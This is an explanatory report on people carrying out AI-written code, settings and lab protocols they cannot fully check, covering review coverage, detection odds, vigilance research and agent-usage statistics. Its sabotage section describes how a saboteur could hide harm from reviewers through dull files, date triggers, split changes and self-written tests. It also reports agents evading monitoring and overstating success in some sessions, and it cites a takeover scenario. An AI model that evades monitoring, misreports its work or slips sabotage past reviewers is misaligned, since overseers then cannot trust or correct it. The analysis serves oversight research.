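# People carrying out AI-written instructions they cannot realistically check

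## What it means to carry out instructions one cannot check

AI systems now write many of the instructions that people carry out at work, such as computer code, settings for servers and networks, and step-by-step procedures for laboratory experiments. A person usually still merges the code, applies the settings or pipettes the reagents, and organisations often count that person as a safeguard. The safeguard works only if the person can tell a sound instruction from a harmful one, and people often lack the time or knowledge to do that.

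In November 2025 the developer Joel Reymont submitted a large AI-written change to the OCaml compiler, the program that turns source code in the OCaml programming language into something a machine can run. In the OCaml forum thread *Artisanal Coding Is Dead, Long Live Artisanal Coding!*, Reymont called the change "massive" but said it would be "fun to review and poke holes in". Reymont also wrote there of AI-written work, "It's my code and my responsibility!" But in the discussion of the change itself, Reymont explained one choice by writing, "Beats me. AI decided to do so and I didn't question it", which the programmer joshua stein (2025) quoted in a note. 21CTO's *Why OCaml Maintainers Rejected a 13,000‑Line AI‑Generated Pull Request* reports that the maintainers turned the change down over copyright, a poor fit with the project's practices and a lack of people to review it.

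Suppose a maintainer had accepted those 13,000 lines before lunch. Reading them at one line every two seconds would take more than seven hours. A company that later installed the new compiler would have known that a maintainer approved the change, but not whether the maintainer had understood the code, skimmed it, or trusted Reymont, who had trusted the AI.

Four terms distinguish these possibilities. The executor is the person who performs, runs, merges or approves what an AI has written. An audit is a check good enough that the executor knows what an instruction will do before carrying it out. Review is any human look at the instruction before it takes effect, however brief. Approval is letting the instruction proceed, with or without review. Organisations mostly record approvals, which don't show whether an audit took place.

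Even the executor may not know whether they have understood the instructions. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis (2026) points out that programmers who change unfamiliar code by hand must first understand it, or the change will not work. This built-in control gate, as Spinellis calls it, disappears when an AI writes the change and the automatic tests pass, because nothing forces reviewers to find out whether they have understood the code. Psychologists have found that people overrate their understanding of how devices such as sewing machines and can openers work, and Spinellis expects the same of code. A reviewer can therefore report in good faith that they audited the code when they did not.

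The quality of a check can be measured. *Position* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines the verifiability of an AI's output as the expected agreement between a person's judgement of it and the correct judgement. This is a useful start, but a useless check can still get a high agreement score. If five of 100 changes are faulty, a reviewer who approves everything is right 95 times but lets all five faults through. Using two separate rates avoids this problem. The detection rate is the share of faulty or harmful instructions that a check stops, which is zero for this reviewer. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound instructions that a check wrongly stops. Both rates would be 100% for a reviewer who rejected everything, and no work would get done.

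### Three forms of execution

At a laboratory bench, the executor works by hand through a protocol, a written step-by-step procedure. It might include these steps: thaw the bacteria on ice, add the DNA, hold the tube at 42°C for 45 seconds. The work takes hours or days. The executor has to read every step to perform it, and sometimes sees that something has gone wrong, such as a solution turning cloudy or nothing growing on the plate. By then the material is usually used up, and steps such as mixing two liquids can't be undone.

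Running or merging code is much faster. A programmer who wants to change a shared codebase opens a pull request, a proposed change that others can review before somebody merges it. Reviewers normally look at a diff, which shows the lines added and removed. What the new lines do depends on the code around them, most of which the diff leaves out. Many people skip review and run a script on their own machine straight from a chat window. Configurations, the settings that determine how a computer system behaves, are applied in the same ways. The length of a configuration change is a poor guide to its effect, since one altered word can open a private file store to the public.

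A person who works with a coding agent may approve single actions long before there is a finished text to look at. A coding agent is an AI system that writes code, runs commands and edits files to finish a task. Chatbots used to produce only short snippets, which programmers copied into their editors, according to *When AI builds itself* by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. An agent needs no one to copy its code, but its makers can keep a person involved by having it stop at certain points and display a permission prompt, a request to allow one action such as installing a package or deleting a folder. The person sees only one command at a time, though whether it is sensible may depend on the commands that came before it and on what follows. One person may also have several agents at work. For example, the Copilot app that GitHub showed in October 2026 runs agents on several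 codebases in parallel, according to Constantin (2026), in *GitHub Universe*.

People who approve an instruction may have read and understood very different amounts of it. A bench worker who finished a protocol has read all of it, but may not know why any step is there. A programmer who merged a pull request may or may not have opened the diff. Someone who allowed a command had it on the screen, but possibly no other part of the plan it belongs to.

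### Four obstacles to an audit

Sometimes there is too much to read. *575 Pull Requests in Three Weeks* (2026), written by people who maintain packages on CPAN, the public archive of Perl software, describes AI-assisted maintenance under a written policy that a human maintainer reviews every pull request before merging it. That is about 27 pull requests a day, including weekends, and the policy doesn't specify how long a review should take. AI systems also tend to write more than the job needs. On SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real bug reports, Wang and colleagues found that the agents' fixes were consistently longer than the reference fixes, even where the agents had a high success rate.

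A lack of expertise is harder to notice in oneself. If the protocol called for keeping the bacteria at 42°C for 45 minutes instead of 45 seconds, an experienced molecular biologist would stop, because a short burst of heat gets DNA into the cells and a long one will kill most of them. A new assistant would find the number and unit plausible. Software has the same problem, and it affects the people who rely on AI most. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the company Sonar in which less experienced developers reported both the largest productivity gains and the most trouble reviewing what agents produced.

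Someone carrying out AI-written instructions may have the skill and time to check them but lack the context. A contributor to a project run by the software company Modular described such a case in the forum thread *Rethinking the AI-Tool Use Policy for the agentic era*. The contribution was a pair of small text functions that would take about an hour to write by hand, or about five minutes to draft with an AI and review. The maintainers would have rejected it either way because of project constraints that were not obvious to the contributor. Examining the functions would not have revealed those constraints, because the information was in earlier discussions among the maintainers.

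Some effects appear only when instructions are carried out. Anthropic reports that a routine upgrade in its own systems began crashing tens of thousands of AI training jobs. The cause was one obscure debugging setting, which someone reading the upgrade would have had little reason to suspect. Claude found it in about two hours by trying one setting at a time on the running jobs, work that Anthropic estimates would normally take two to three days. Reading is also not enough to check a common kind of installation command, which fetches a script from a web address and immediately runs it. The person running the command can understand every character of it and still not know what it will do, because that depends on what the address serves at that moment.

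The right remedy depends on the obstacle. More reading time helps when there is too much to read, but it doesn't help an assistant who cannot tell 45 seconds from 45 minutes. Training doesn't give the assistant the contents of a discussion they never saw. When effects appear only on execution, the natural remedy is an outcome check, which tests what an instruction did instead of reviewing its text, preferably on a copy of the system where damage does not matter. However, Wang and colleagues note that AI tools now often write the tests together with the code, so the tests are no longer independent evidence, and the user must check whether they capture what the user wanted as well as checking the code.

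### Mistakes and sabotage

A harmful instruction can be a mistake or sabotage. A mistake is harm that nobody intended, such as a wrong unit or a forgotten case, while sabotage is deliberate. The saboteur might be an AI model pursuing its own aim, or an outsider who has tampered with the tool or planted text where an agent will read and follow it. The source makes little difference to the person carrying out the instruction, because in either case the harm was chosen to get past the check.

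A review that works well against mistakes can fail against sabotage because a saboteur chooses where to put the harm. A mistake is as likely to land in a line the reviewer reads closely as in one the reviewer skips, and it often breaks something visibly, so that a test fails or the program stops. A saboteur can put the harm in the dullest file of a long change, make it look like an ordinary slip in case someone finds it, and have it take effect only on a certain date or for a certain user, so that every test passes beforehand. If the saboteur also writes the tests, they will pass anyway. A detection rate measured on accidental bugs is therefore not an estimate of the detection rate for sabotage, and may be far too high.

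Crude sabotage can be easier to catch than a subtle mistake if the reviewer is looking for sabotage. Suppose a change to a bank's software rounds interest the wrong way and also sends a copy of the customer list to an unknown address. A security specialist who searches the change for network connections and passwords will find the second fault in a minute but may never look at the arithmetic. An accountant might find the rounding error and miss the data leak.

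The line between honest mistakes and sabotage was sharper when the author was human. Spinellis lists the many ways programmers go wrong, from slips of attention to overconfidence, and argues that a colleague who thinks differently has a fair chance of spotting most of the resulting faults. Language models generate likely continuations of text, so their faulty code tends to look as plausible as their correct code. An honest AI mistake therefore already has some of the disguise that a saboteur would have to add. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, makes both mistakes and sabotage harder to catch.

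### The growth in volume

Of the four obstacles, volume is the easiest to measure, and it has grown very quickly. Citing the prospectus Anthropic filed with the US securities regulator in October 2026 for a stock-market listing, Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, and that engineers increasingly "direct and review" the work instead of writing code line by line. Daily code per engineer averaged more than 45 times the 2024 level. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), on the amended filing of early November, specifies that this compares the three months to 30 September 2026 with the whole of 2024.

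Anthropic's earlier figures show how recent this is. Claude's share of the code merged at the company was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. By May 2026, Claude's share was above 80%. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

The jump from eight times to 45 times in one quarter deserves some suspicion. The earlier figure counts merged lines. Montoro points out that Anthropic does not define a "contribution" in the prospectus or disclose how much of the code goes into use without human editing, so part of the jump may come from a change in what the company counts. Similar figures have misled before. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said earlier that AI wrote 90% of the code on many of the company's teams, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of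 code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the company-wide average for merged lines at more like 50%.

Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity over quality, and that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. But reviewers still have to read superfluous lines to find out that they are superfluous. If an engineer could check a day's code in half an hour in 2024, checking 45 times as much would take more than 22 hours. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck of AI development if people cannot keep pace with what Claude writes, and already has an automated Claude reviewer check every change before it is merged. Judging by a run over past changes, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, the company's website.

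Anthropic is an extreme case, since it sells the tool and is among its heaviest users, but the same shift is happening on GitHub, the largest site for shared code. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, reports from the company's annual figures that more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026 began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March. The September total of 110 million agent-drafted requests is about six times the March number, or roughly 42 every second. GitHub treats the share as a minimum because it counts only the agents it can detect. Of the agent-drafted requests, 87% change more than one file, compared with 79% of the rest. Merged pull requests, from people and agents together, reached 1.3 billion in the year to September, up from 402 million two years earlier.

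These are counts of code written, proposed and merged. They don't measure how long anyone looked at the code, and they don't cover laboratory protocols or most system settings. Whether the executor should count as a safeguard depends on three further questions. How much of what AI systems write do people review before it takes effect? When they do review it, what share of the mistakes and of the sabotage do they catch? Which changes to the way they work would raise that share?

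## Theory: review capacity, detection odds and the limits of checking

A reviewer can only catch a fault in a line that they read, so reading speed limits what human checking can achieve. Coverage, the share of an AI's output that a person can read in the time available, is

c = min(1, r × h / L)

where r is the reading rate in lines per hour, h is the number of hours and L is the number of lines. At 300 lines an hour, six hours of review cover 1,800 lines, or 18% of a 10,000-line change. At that rate, Reymont's OCaml change would take one maintainer more than 43 hours.

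Published reading rates are old and come from human-written code. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes inspections at IBM in which about four people prepared alone at 125 lines an hour and then went through the code together at 150 lines an hour. Those rates were for operating-system software, and Fagan called them conservative. A team at the insurer Aetna inspected an ordinary business program at 539 lines an hour.

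The figure of 300 is the low end of the hourly rate recommended in AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, on a 2006 study at the network company Cisco. Fifty developers there reviewed every code change for ten months. The article recommends reviewing no more than 300 to 500 lines an hour, and no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time. Reviewers who went faster or took on more code found fewer defects per thousand lines. These limits are less certain than they look, because nobody knew how many defects the code contained, and the company that sold Cisco its review software did the analysis.

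Six hours of careful reading a day is also optimistic. Fagan allowed four, which would reduce the coverage in the example to 12%. Reading faster wouldn't solve the problem either. Getting through 10,000 lines in six hours means reading almost 1,700 an hour, and according to AgileConnection, someone going faster than 1,000 probably isn't looking at the code at all.

### What an approval is worth

Let p be the share of instructions that are bad, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. The share of bad instructions among those that the reviewer approves is

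P(bad | approved) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The numerator is the number of bad instructions the reviewer misses, and the denominator is the number of all instructions the reviewer approves. Suppose 100 of 10,000 instructions are bad and the reviewer never rejects a sound one. With a detection rate of 15%, 85 bad instructions remain among the 9,985 approved, so the risk that an approved instruction is bad falls only from 1% to 0.85%. With a detection rate of 90%, ten remain among 9,910, and the risk is 0.10%.

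| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Risk before review | Risk after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0% | 1% | 0.85% |
| 50% | 50% | 1% | 1.00% |
| 90% | 0% | 1% | 0.10% |
| 90% | 10% | 1% | 0.11% |

A reviewer whose detection and false-alarm rates are both 50% rejects half of all the work. That may look strict, but their approval is no more informative than a coin toss. An approval lowers the risk only if the detection rate is higher than the false-alarm rate.

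False alarms barely affect the risk in the last row, but they create extra work. That reviewer stops 90 bad instructions and 990 sound ones, so colleagues have to sort through eleven false alarms for every real catch. They will probably press the reviewer to object less often, which usually means that the reviewer catches fewer bad instructions.

Some older studies indicate what detection rate to expect for accidental faults. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of programs, 371 and 246, whose developers had reviewed their own work. Code reviews at 200 lines an hour or less found just over half of the defects. In the Aetna project, Fagan credits design and code inspections together with finding 82% of all errors. That total includes only errors found by the end of six months' use, so any still hidden would lower the percentage.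 These figures do not show how often people stop deliberately planted dangers, which later experiments measure directly.

Even a large improvement in detection may not keep up with growth in volume. Suppose a company raises its detection rate for bad changes from 15% to 90% while the number of changes grows 45-fold, as daily code per engineer did at Anthropic. If the share of bad changes stays the same, more than five times as many will get through as before, even though each approval is safer.

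### What spot checks can catch

A reviewer who cannot read everything can still check a sample. If the reviewer reads a share c of the changes and spots a fault in what they read with probability d, their chance of catching any one bad change is c × d. The chance of catching at least one of k bad changes is

1 − (1 − cd)^k

With 18% coverage and a detection rate of 50%, the reviewer has a 9% chance of catching a single bad change and a 61% chance of catching at least one of ten. The chance of catching at least one reaches 95% with 32 bad changes.

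Spot checks therefore suit mistakes that recur. If a coding agent keeps confusing two date formats, a reviewer will eventually find an example and can then search for the rest. But on average the agent will have made the mistake about eleven times by the first catch, which matters if each instance does harm immediately. The same reviewer would miss a single decisive act, such as a command that deletes the backups, 91% of the time. Even a reviewer who noticed every error in the sample would catch it only 18% of the time, because the sample usually won't include it.

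The formula assumes that the reviewer has the same chance of catching each bad change, independently of whether they catch the others. Real faults tend to cluster. If all ten are in a single file that the reviewer either reads or skips, the chance of catching at least one drops from 61% to 18%. Repeated errors cause a similar problem. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the reviewer knows enough to recognise a certain error, and that a reviewer who does will spot every copy they read. The chance of catching at least one of ten copies is then 43%.

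A saboteur can weaken the assumption much more by choosing where to put the harm. If reviewers always open the login code and never open the test data, coverage of the test data is zero, whatever the average coverage is. Drawing the sample at random after the work is finished removes that advantage. The saboteur can still disguise the harm, which lowers d, or split it between two changes that each look harmless. A random 18% sample will include both changes only about 3% of the time. Random checks work better against a saboteur who needs many separate acts to succeed, because discovering one may expose the whole plan.

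Reviewers can improve on these odds by reading the riskiest parts first. Measuring coverage by lines treats a payment routine and a list of button colours as equally important. Prioritising by risk helps considerably with honest mistakes but less with sabotage, because an attacker can usually guess which parts reviewers consider risky.

### Why detection rates fall

The formulas treat the detection rate as fixed, but it depends on the state of the person checking. Psychologists have studied this dependence for decades in pilots, radiologists and others who monitor machines or search for rare dangers.

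*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on two related problems. Complacency is a failure to monitor a machine closely enough, and it appears when other tasks compete for the person's attention. Automation bias leads to errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* applies these terms to code, where accepting a duplicated routine would be an error of commission and failing to notice a missing test would be an error of omission.

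The review found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, so telling reviewers to be careful is unlikely to be enough. Adding a second reviewer may also help less than expected, because automation bias affects teams too. Two people who each catch half of the faults would together catch 75% if their errors were independent, but less if both check less carefully in the same places because the AI's work looks finished.

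*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) shows why the bias is so persistent. In its experiment, correct computer advice reduced participants' prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect advice increased them by 86.6%. When the system failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people who worked without it. If cases with good and bad advice are otherwise equally difficult, these figures imply that the system reduces errors overall as long as it is right more than about 60% of the time. Relying on it can therefore be sensible even though it makes people worse at noticing its failures. A reviewer who relies on passing tests or on an AI's summary of its own change is in a similar position.

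Research since the 1940s has found that vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens, declines the longer a person watches. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (2017) cites studies in which people could not sustain attention efficiently over hours. Operators of very reliable systems also tend to underestimate the chance of a failure. Fagan noticed a similar decline in code inspection. Most teams found fewer errors after two hours, then recovered after a different activity. Six hours of checking in one sitting are therefore less effective than the coverage formula implies.

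In laboratory searches, people are much more likely to miss an object when it seldom appears. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) reports that untrained searchers may miss 40% or more of targets when they are present in 10% or fewer of the images. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites similar findings for radiologists, airport screeners and drivers.

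*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. People's threshold, which is how much evidence they want before they report a target, rose sharply, by 1.8 standard deviations on the paper's scale. There was no reliable change in their sensitivity, which is how well they can tell a target from everything else.

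Suppose that in code review a bad change looks, on average, two standard deviations more suspicious than a sound one, and that suspicion follows a bell curve for both. A reviewer with a threshold halfway between the two averages detects 84% of bad changes and wrongly stops 16% of sound ones. If months of sound code then raise the threshold by one standard deviation, the reviewer detects only 50% of bad changes and stops 2% of sound ones. If 1% of submitted changes are bad, the share of approved changes that are bad rises from 0.19% to 0.51%, although the reviewer's skill has not changed. Colleagues may even be pleased to see fewer false alarms.

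Better AI could therefore weaken the check on its own work. Suppose a new model reduces the share of bad changes from 10% to 1%, but reviewers go from missing 10% of bad changes to missing 40% because they no longer expect to find any. If they never reject a good change, the share of approved changes that are bad falls from 1.1% to 0.4%. That is less than a threefold improvement, even though the model's own error rate fell tenfold.

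The laboratory numbers may not apply directly to code. Searching a picture for a knife is different from working out what a program does. Caruso and colleagues also found larger effects in smaller studies, which may be a sign that journals publish striking results more readily. The shift in threshold was larger when participants learned after every answer whether they had been right. Code reviewers seldom get feedback that quickly, so the effect on them may be smaller. Professional experience, however, made no significant difference.

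The best remedy depends on why people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of the rare targets to wandering attention. If they are right, shorter sessions should help, but if the threshold is the main cause, reviewers need to see bad examples more often. One research team tried seven changes to the search task, and only bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, improved detection of rare ones. Those bursts also increased false alarms.

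### Is checking easier than producing?

Everything so far assumes that a sufficiently careful reader could recognise a bad instruction. Eliezer Yudkowsky denies this for plans from AI systems much more capable than people, in *AGI Ruin*, an essay on the website of MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The argument has three premises:

1. The AI is more capable than people in the field where they use it, so it considers options that would not occur to them.
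2. Its output takes effect through the real world, which people understand only in part, so they cannot tell by inspection whether the consequences will be good.
3. A plan that achieves what people could not achieve alone relies on facts they do not know, so they cannot work out all its results from what they do know.

Yudkowsky concludes that if an AI plan were powerful enough to save the world from other dangerous AI, people could not check it before carrying it out. The essay compares this to showing someone in the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. They could study every part and still not understand why cold air comes out, because they would not know the physics. In Yudkowsky's catastrophe scenario, an AI orders proteins by email and bribes or persuades someone to mix them, and that person does not know they are working for an AI.

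The second premise is too broad on its own, because people never foresee all the consequences of a new drug or bridge, yet they rule out many unacceptable ones. The third premise covers only plans based on knowledge that people lack, so it doesn't apply to most of the code and protocols that AI systems write today. Yudkowsky's answer to the comparison with drugs and bridges is that nobody could guarantee the safety of a plan from an equally intelligent human who was trying to deceive them, let alone from something more intelligent.

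In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, calls the claim that people couldn't verify such plans "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He bases this on practical experience in research and development, where "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". For example, an engineer who could not invent a better battery can still measure how much charge one holds. The essay doesn't argue this point in detail, and the appeal to experience works only if what holds for human work also holds for the work of a much more capable AI.

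That premise is open to doubt. People prefer to hand over work that they can check, so their experience contains too many easy cases. It also includes few cases where the person doing the work was both more skilled and wanted to deceive them. Their experience is still some evidence, because people regularly make good use of work they could not have produced.

Checking something can be harder than producing it. In computer science, anyone can write a program that stops, such as one that prints a word and ends, but no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. The belief that checking is easier often comes from puzzles such as sudoku, whose solutions are quick to check once found. Such puzzles belong to a class of problems called NP, where checking is easy by definition, so they are weak evidence about problems outside it.

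A reviewer can get around this result by refusing any program that is not obviously sound. The author then has to write something simpler or supply evidence. For example, an author can easily multiply two large primes, but confirming that the result is the product of exactly two primes can be very hard. It becomes easy if the author supplies the primes. The reviewer's strategy fails if a hostile author can make a bad program look obviously sound. A second checker might then point out the flaw, which is usually much easier to confirm than to find. But if no one reports a flaw, the reviewer still doesn't know whether there is one.

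A mathematical proof is the most favourable case for Christiano. It may take years to find, but a reader can check each step against the ones before it, and an author's cleverness or dishonesty cannot make a false step valid. A valid proof has no hidden effects that could later make it invalid, so Yudkowsky's second premise does not apply. Long proofs can still exhaust human readers, which is one reason to have a machine check them. Even when the proof is valid, the reader must also check that it proves the theorem they wanted.

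How hard a program is to check depends on what the reviewer wants to know. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato show that, in a precise mathematical sense, discovering true statements about a program is harder than checking statements that somebody has supplied. This supports Christiano's position, provided the program's author supplies the statements. They also prove a version of Rice's theorem, under which no general method can correctly settle every non-trivial question about what programs do. A reviewer can quickly test whether a sorting program puts a list in order. But to be sure that it never does anything else, such as sending the list to a stranger on one particular date, the reviewer has to consider every possible input and circumstance, and a hundred test runs won't cover them all.

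A laboratory protocol is the hardest of the three to check by reading, even though it may fit on one page, because its effects depend on chemistry and biology that the page does not contain. A specialist can check a familiar procedure against published versions, but a new procedure could rely on an effect that no specialist knows, as in Yudkowsky's air conditioner example. Christiano's battery test still partly applies, because a researcher can measure whether the experiment produced the intended result. But the researcher can do this only after somebody has mixed the reagents, and the measurement would not reveal an unintended product that nobody thought to test for.

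## Usage records: how much review takes place

Detection rates matter only if somebody reviews the instruction before it takes effect. Coding agents and code-sharing sites record some signs of review, such as whether a user allowed a command or who commented on a pull request. These logs cover far more people than an experiment could, and they don't rely on anyone's memory. However, they are limited to software, because a researcher who reads a protocol at the bench leaves no such record.

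### Permission prompts and plans

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). An earlier Anthropic engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives 93%. Neither article specifies how many users or which months its figure covers. Both promote an automated check that replaces most of the prompts, so Anthropic had an interest in showing that manual approval is weak.

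The 97% approval rate does not show how carefully people read, because most of the commands are probably safe and routine, as Anthropic acknowledges, and even a careful reader would approve nearly all of them. Suppose users see 10,000 prompts and reject 300. If 100 of the commands are dangerous, the rejections could include all of them or none. If 600 are dangerous, users have stopped at most half. Measuring the share of dangerous commands that users reject requires knowing which commands are dangerous. Anthropic knew this in a separate trial, where it showed a planted dangerous command to each of 1,053 paid testers.

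Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, so they don't simply agree to everything they are shown. But a user may reject a plan without finding a fault in it, because they prefer another approach or thought of a new requirement while reading.

People may also have more to say about plans than about permission prompts because plans cover decisions they usually make themselves, while prompts cover details they have usually left to the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

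Users also have much more to read after the plan. In the same sessions, each user message led to an average of about ten actions and 2,400 words of output, which would take ten minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Users whom Anthropic's classifier rated as experts in their task got about 3,200 words per message, compared with roughly 600 for novices, so the people best able to check the work also have the most to check.

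Agents run many commands without asking anyone for approval. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which an agent can use to install programs, move data or delete files. The 62% includes both people who clicked once and people who never see a prompt. Anthropic also does not separate sessions on a live system from those in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a bad command can do little damage.

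Users can also write rules that let the agent run certain shell commands without asking. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. A narrow rule might allow only a program that formats code. But 5% had a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% had one allowing a general-purpose interpreter such as Python. Anthropic considers the two practically equivalent, since an agent that can run any Python script can do almost anything. It is unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule.

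The rejection rate fell from 7% to 3% between Anthropic's two articles, although these exemptions should have raised it. If people exempt routine commands first, a larger share of the commands they still see should be unusual, and they should reject more of them. Users may have become less attentive, but newer models may also have proposed fewer bad commands, and the two figures may cover different groups of users. Since mid-August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have used the automated check by default, so fewer people see the prompts and the comparison will soon be hard to repeat.

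### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people's supervision of agents changes with experience, using data on Claude Code users who had signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the moment the agent stops), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

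Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the AI, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each action. That is plausible, but some of the rise in interruptions would happen even if people paid no more attention, because users who turn off approval prompts can no longer object by declining one and have to interrupt instead. Anthropic also points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that newcomers approve actions manually because that was the default setting.

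The users with 750 sessions are also unusual. They signed up after 19 September and reached that number by mid-February, so they averaged about five sessions a day. Users who distrusted the agent from the start probably never ran that many.

In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason for interrupting Claude was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and 7% because the user had already received enough help. Most interruptions therefore don't look like someone stopping a dangerous command. Interrupting works well when an agent is slowly heading in the wrong direction, but if a single command deletes a database, the user sees the problem only after the data is gone, whereas declining a prompt stops the command before it runs.

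Fewer interventions can also mean that the agent needs less help. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Over the same months, Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

The February study also covers agents that other companies have built on Claude, using a sample of almost a million individual actions. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex. These percentages are upper bounds because Claude classified the actions, and researchers found that it sometimes detected a person where there was none, for example when the agent was processing a message that someone had written earlier. Involvement also does not imply review, since a person who gives an order and never looks at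 the result counts as involved. However, a customer's staff may review the work later in a system that Anthropic cannot see.

Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Checking beforehand matters most for these actions, because they can't be undone if the outcome turns out to be wrong. The averages do not show how many of them a person saw before they were carried out.

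### Whole sessions from volunteers

Outsiders can't check company statistics like these, but one large collection of sessions is public. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from January to September 2026, drawn from 589 users and more than 700 public codebases. All the users had installed Entire, a tool that records what they and the agent write and links each session to a commit (a set of changes saved to the codebase).

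The programmers in this sample are volunteers and early adopters of a new tool, which could affect the results. They also agreed to let strangers read their conversations with an agent, which might make them more careful. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own codebase, and none come from private company code. If a user abandons everything the agent wrote, the session never enters the collection, so the worst failures are probably missing.

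In 41% of the sessions, agents wrote more than 99% of the code that users committed, which is known as vibe coding. In 25%, people wrote all of the committed code themselves and used the agent for other things, such as explaining existing code. The share of vibe-coded sessions rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in the most recent months.

Users of Claude Code pushed back or interrupted on 50.2% of their prompts. They interrupted on 4.5%. On the other 45.7%, they sent a message after the agent had stopped, in which they corrected it, refused its work or reported that something was broken. This is compatible with a 3% rejection rate for permission prompts because the two figures measure responses at different moments. Users can write "This still doesn't work", which counts as pushback, without reading any code, so much of the pushback may come from informal outcome checks, such as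 running the program.

The 50.2% figure is also approximate. A language model labelled the messages, and in a test on 100 of them, it matched the human label for whether a message was pushback in 79 cases. It also counted a user's change of mind as a correction.

The sessions support Anthropic's finding that people intervene at the planning stage. Presenting a finished plan makes up 0.1% of all agent actions, but was the last action in 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted. If the logs record a rejected plan as an interruption, this is the same behaviour that Anthropic measured, in a different sample.

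Users pushed back about as often in vibe coding as in other sessions, so people who let the agent write all the code still challenge some of its work. But they can only challenge problems they notice. Users complain about a broken button within minutes, but may never see any sign that a line of code is leaking passwords.

### How much agent code people keep

Baumann and colleagues also measured how much of the agents' code ended up in commits. They replayed every edit in order, tagged each line as old or written by the agent, and compared the result with what the user committed. Users committed, unchanged, 59.4% of all the lines the agents wrote and 65.4% of the lines that remained after the agents replaced some of their own code. Most of the loss was code that people chose not to commit.

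The researchers could do this calculation only for the 48% of sessions they could match cleanly to commits. It also counts a line as lost if the user moved it to another file or reworded it, though this seems rare. When the researchers checked 100 deletions by hand, 92 had not reappeared in any form.

Users who discard a third of the agent's final version are being selective, but they may not have read the rest. They could throw away one file because the program crashed and keep another because it ran. In vibe-coding sessions, 65.0% of the agent's total output survived, compared with 55.9% where people and agents wrote the code together. Baumann and colleagues point out that the higher survival rate could mean better code or less scrutiny.

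Vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 possible security problems per 1,000 lines, as measured by Semgrep, a program that searches code for patterns known to be risky. That is about 3.8 times the rate for code that people wrote themselves (0.12). The rate was only slightly higher than the human one, at 0.15, where people and agents shared the writing. This would fit the idea that people catch problems in code they work on, although they may also keep the riskier parts for themselves.

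The 3.8 figure is rough. A Semgrep finding is a warning about code that an attacker may not be able to exploit. A third of all findings come from one rule about how automated build scripts refer to outside components, so the gap may partly depend on who writes build scripts. The rate across all commits was 0.13, which is possible only if vibe-coded commits made up a few per cent of the lines counted. The human-written commits must therefore have been very large in total, and any imported or automatically generated files in them could have lowered the human rate.

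Some of the problems that reviewers need to catch are misconduct by the agent. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis that found severe evasion of monitoring in 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions and severe overstatement of success in 1.8%.

### Who reviews agents' pull requests

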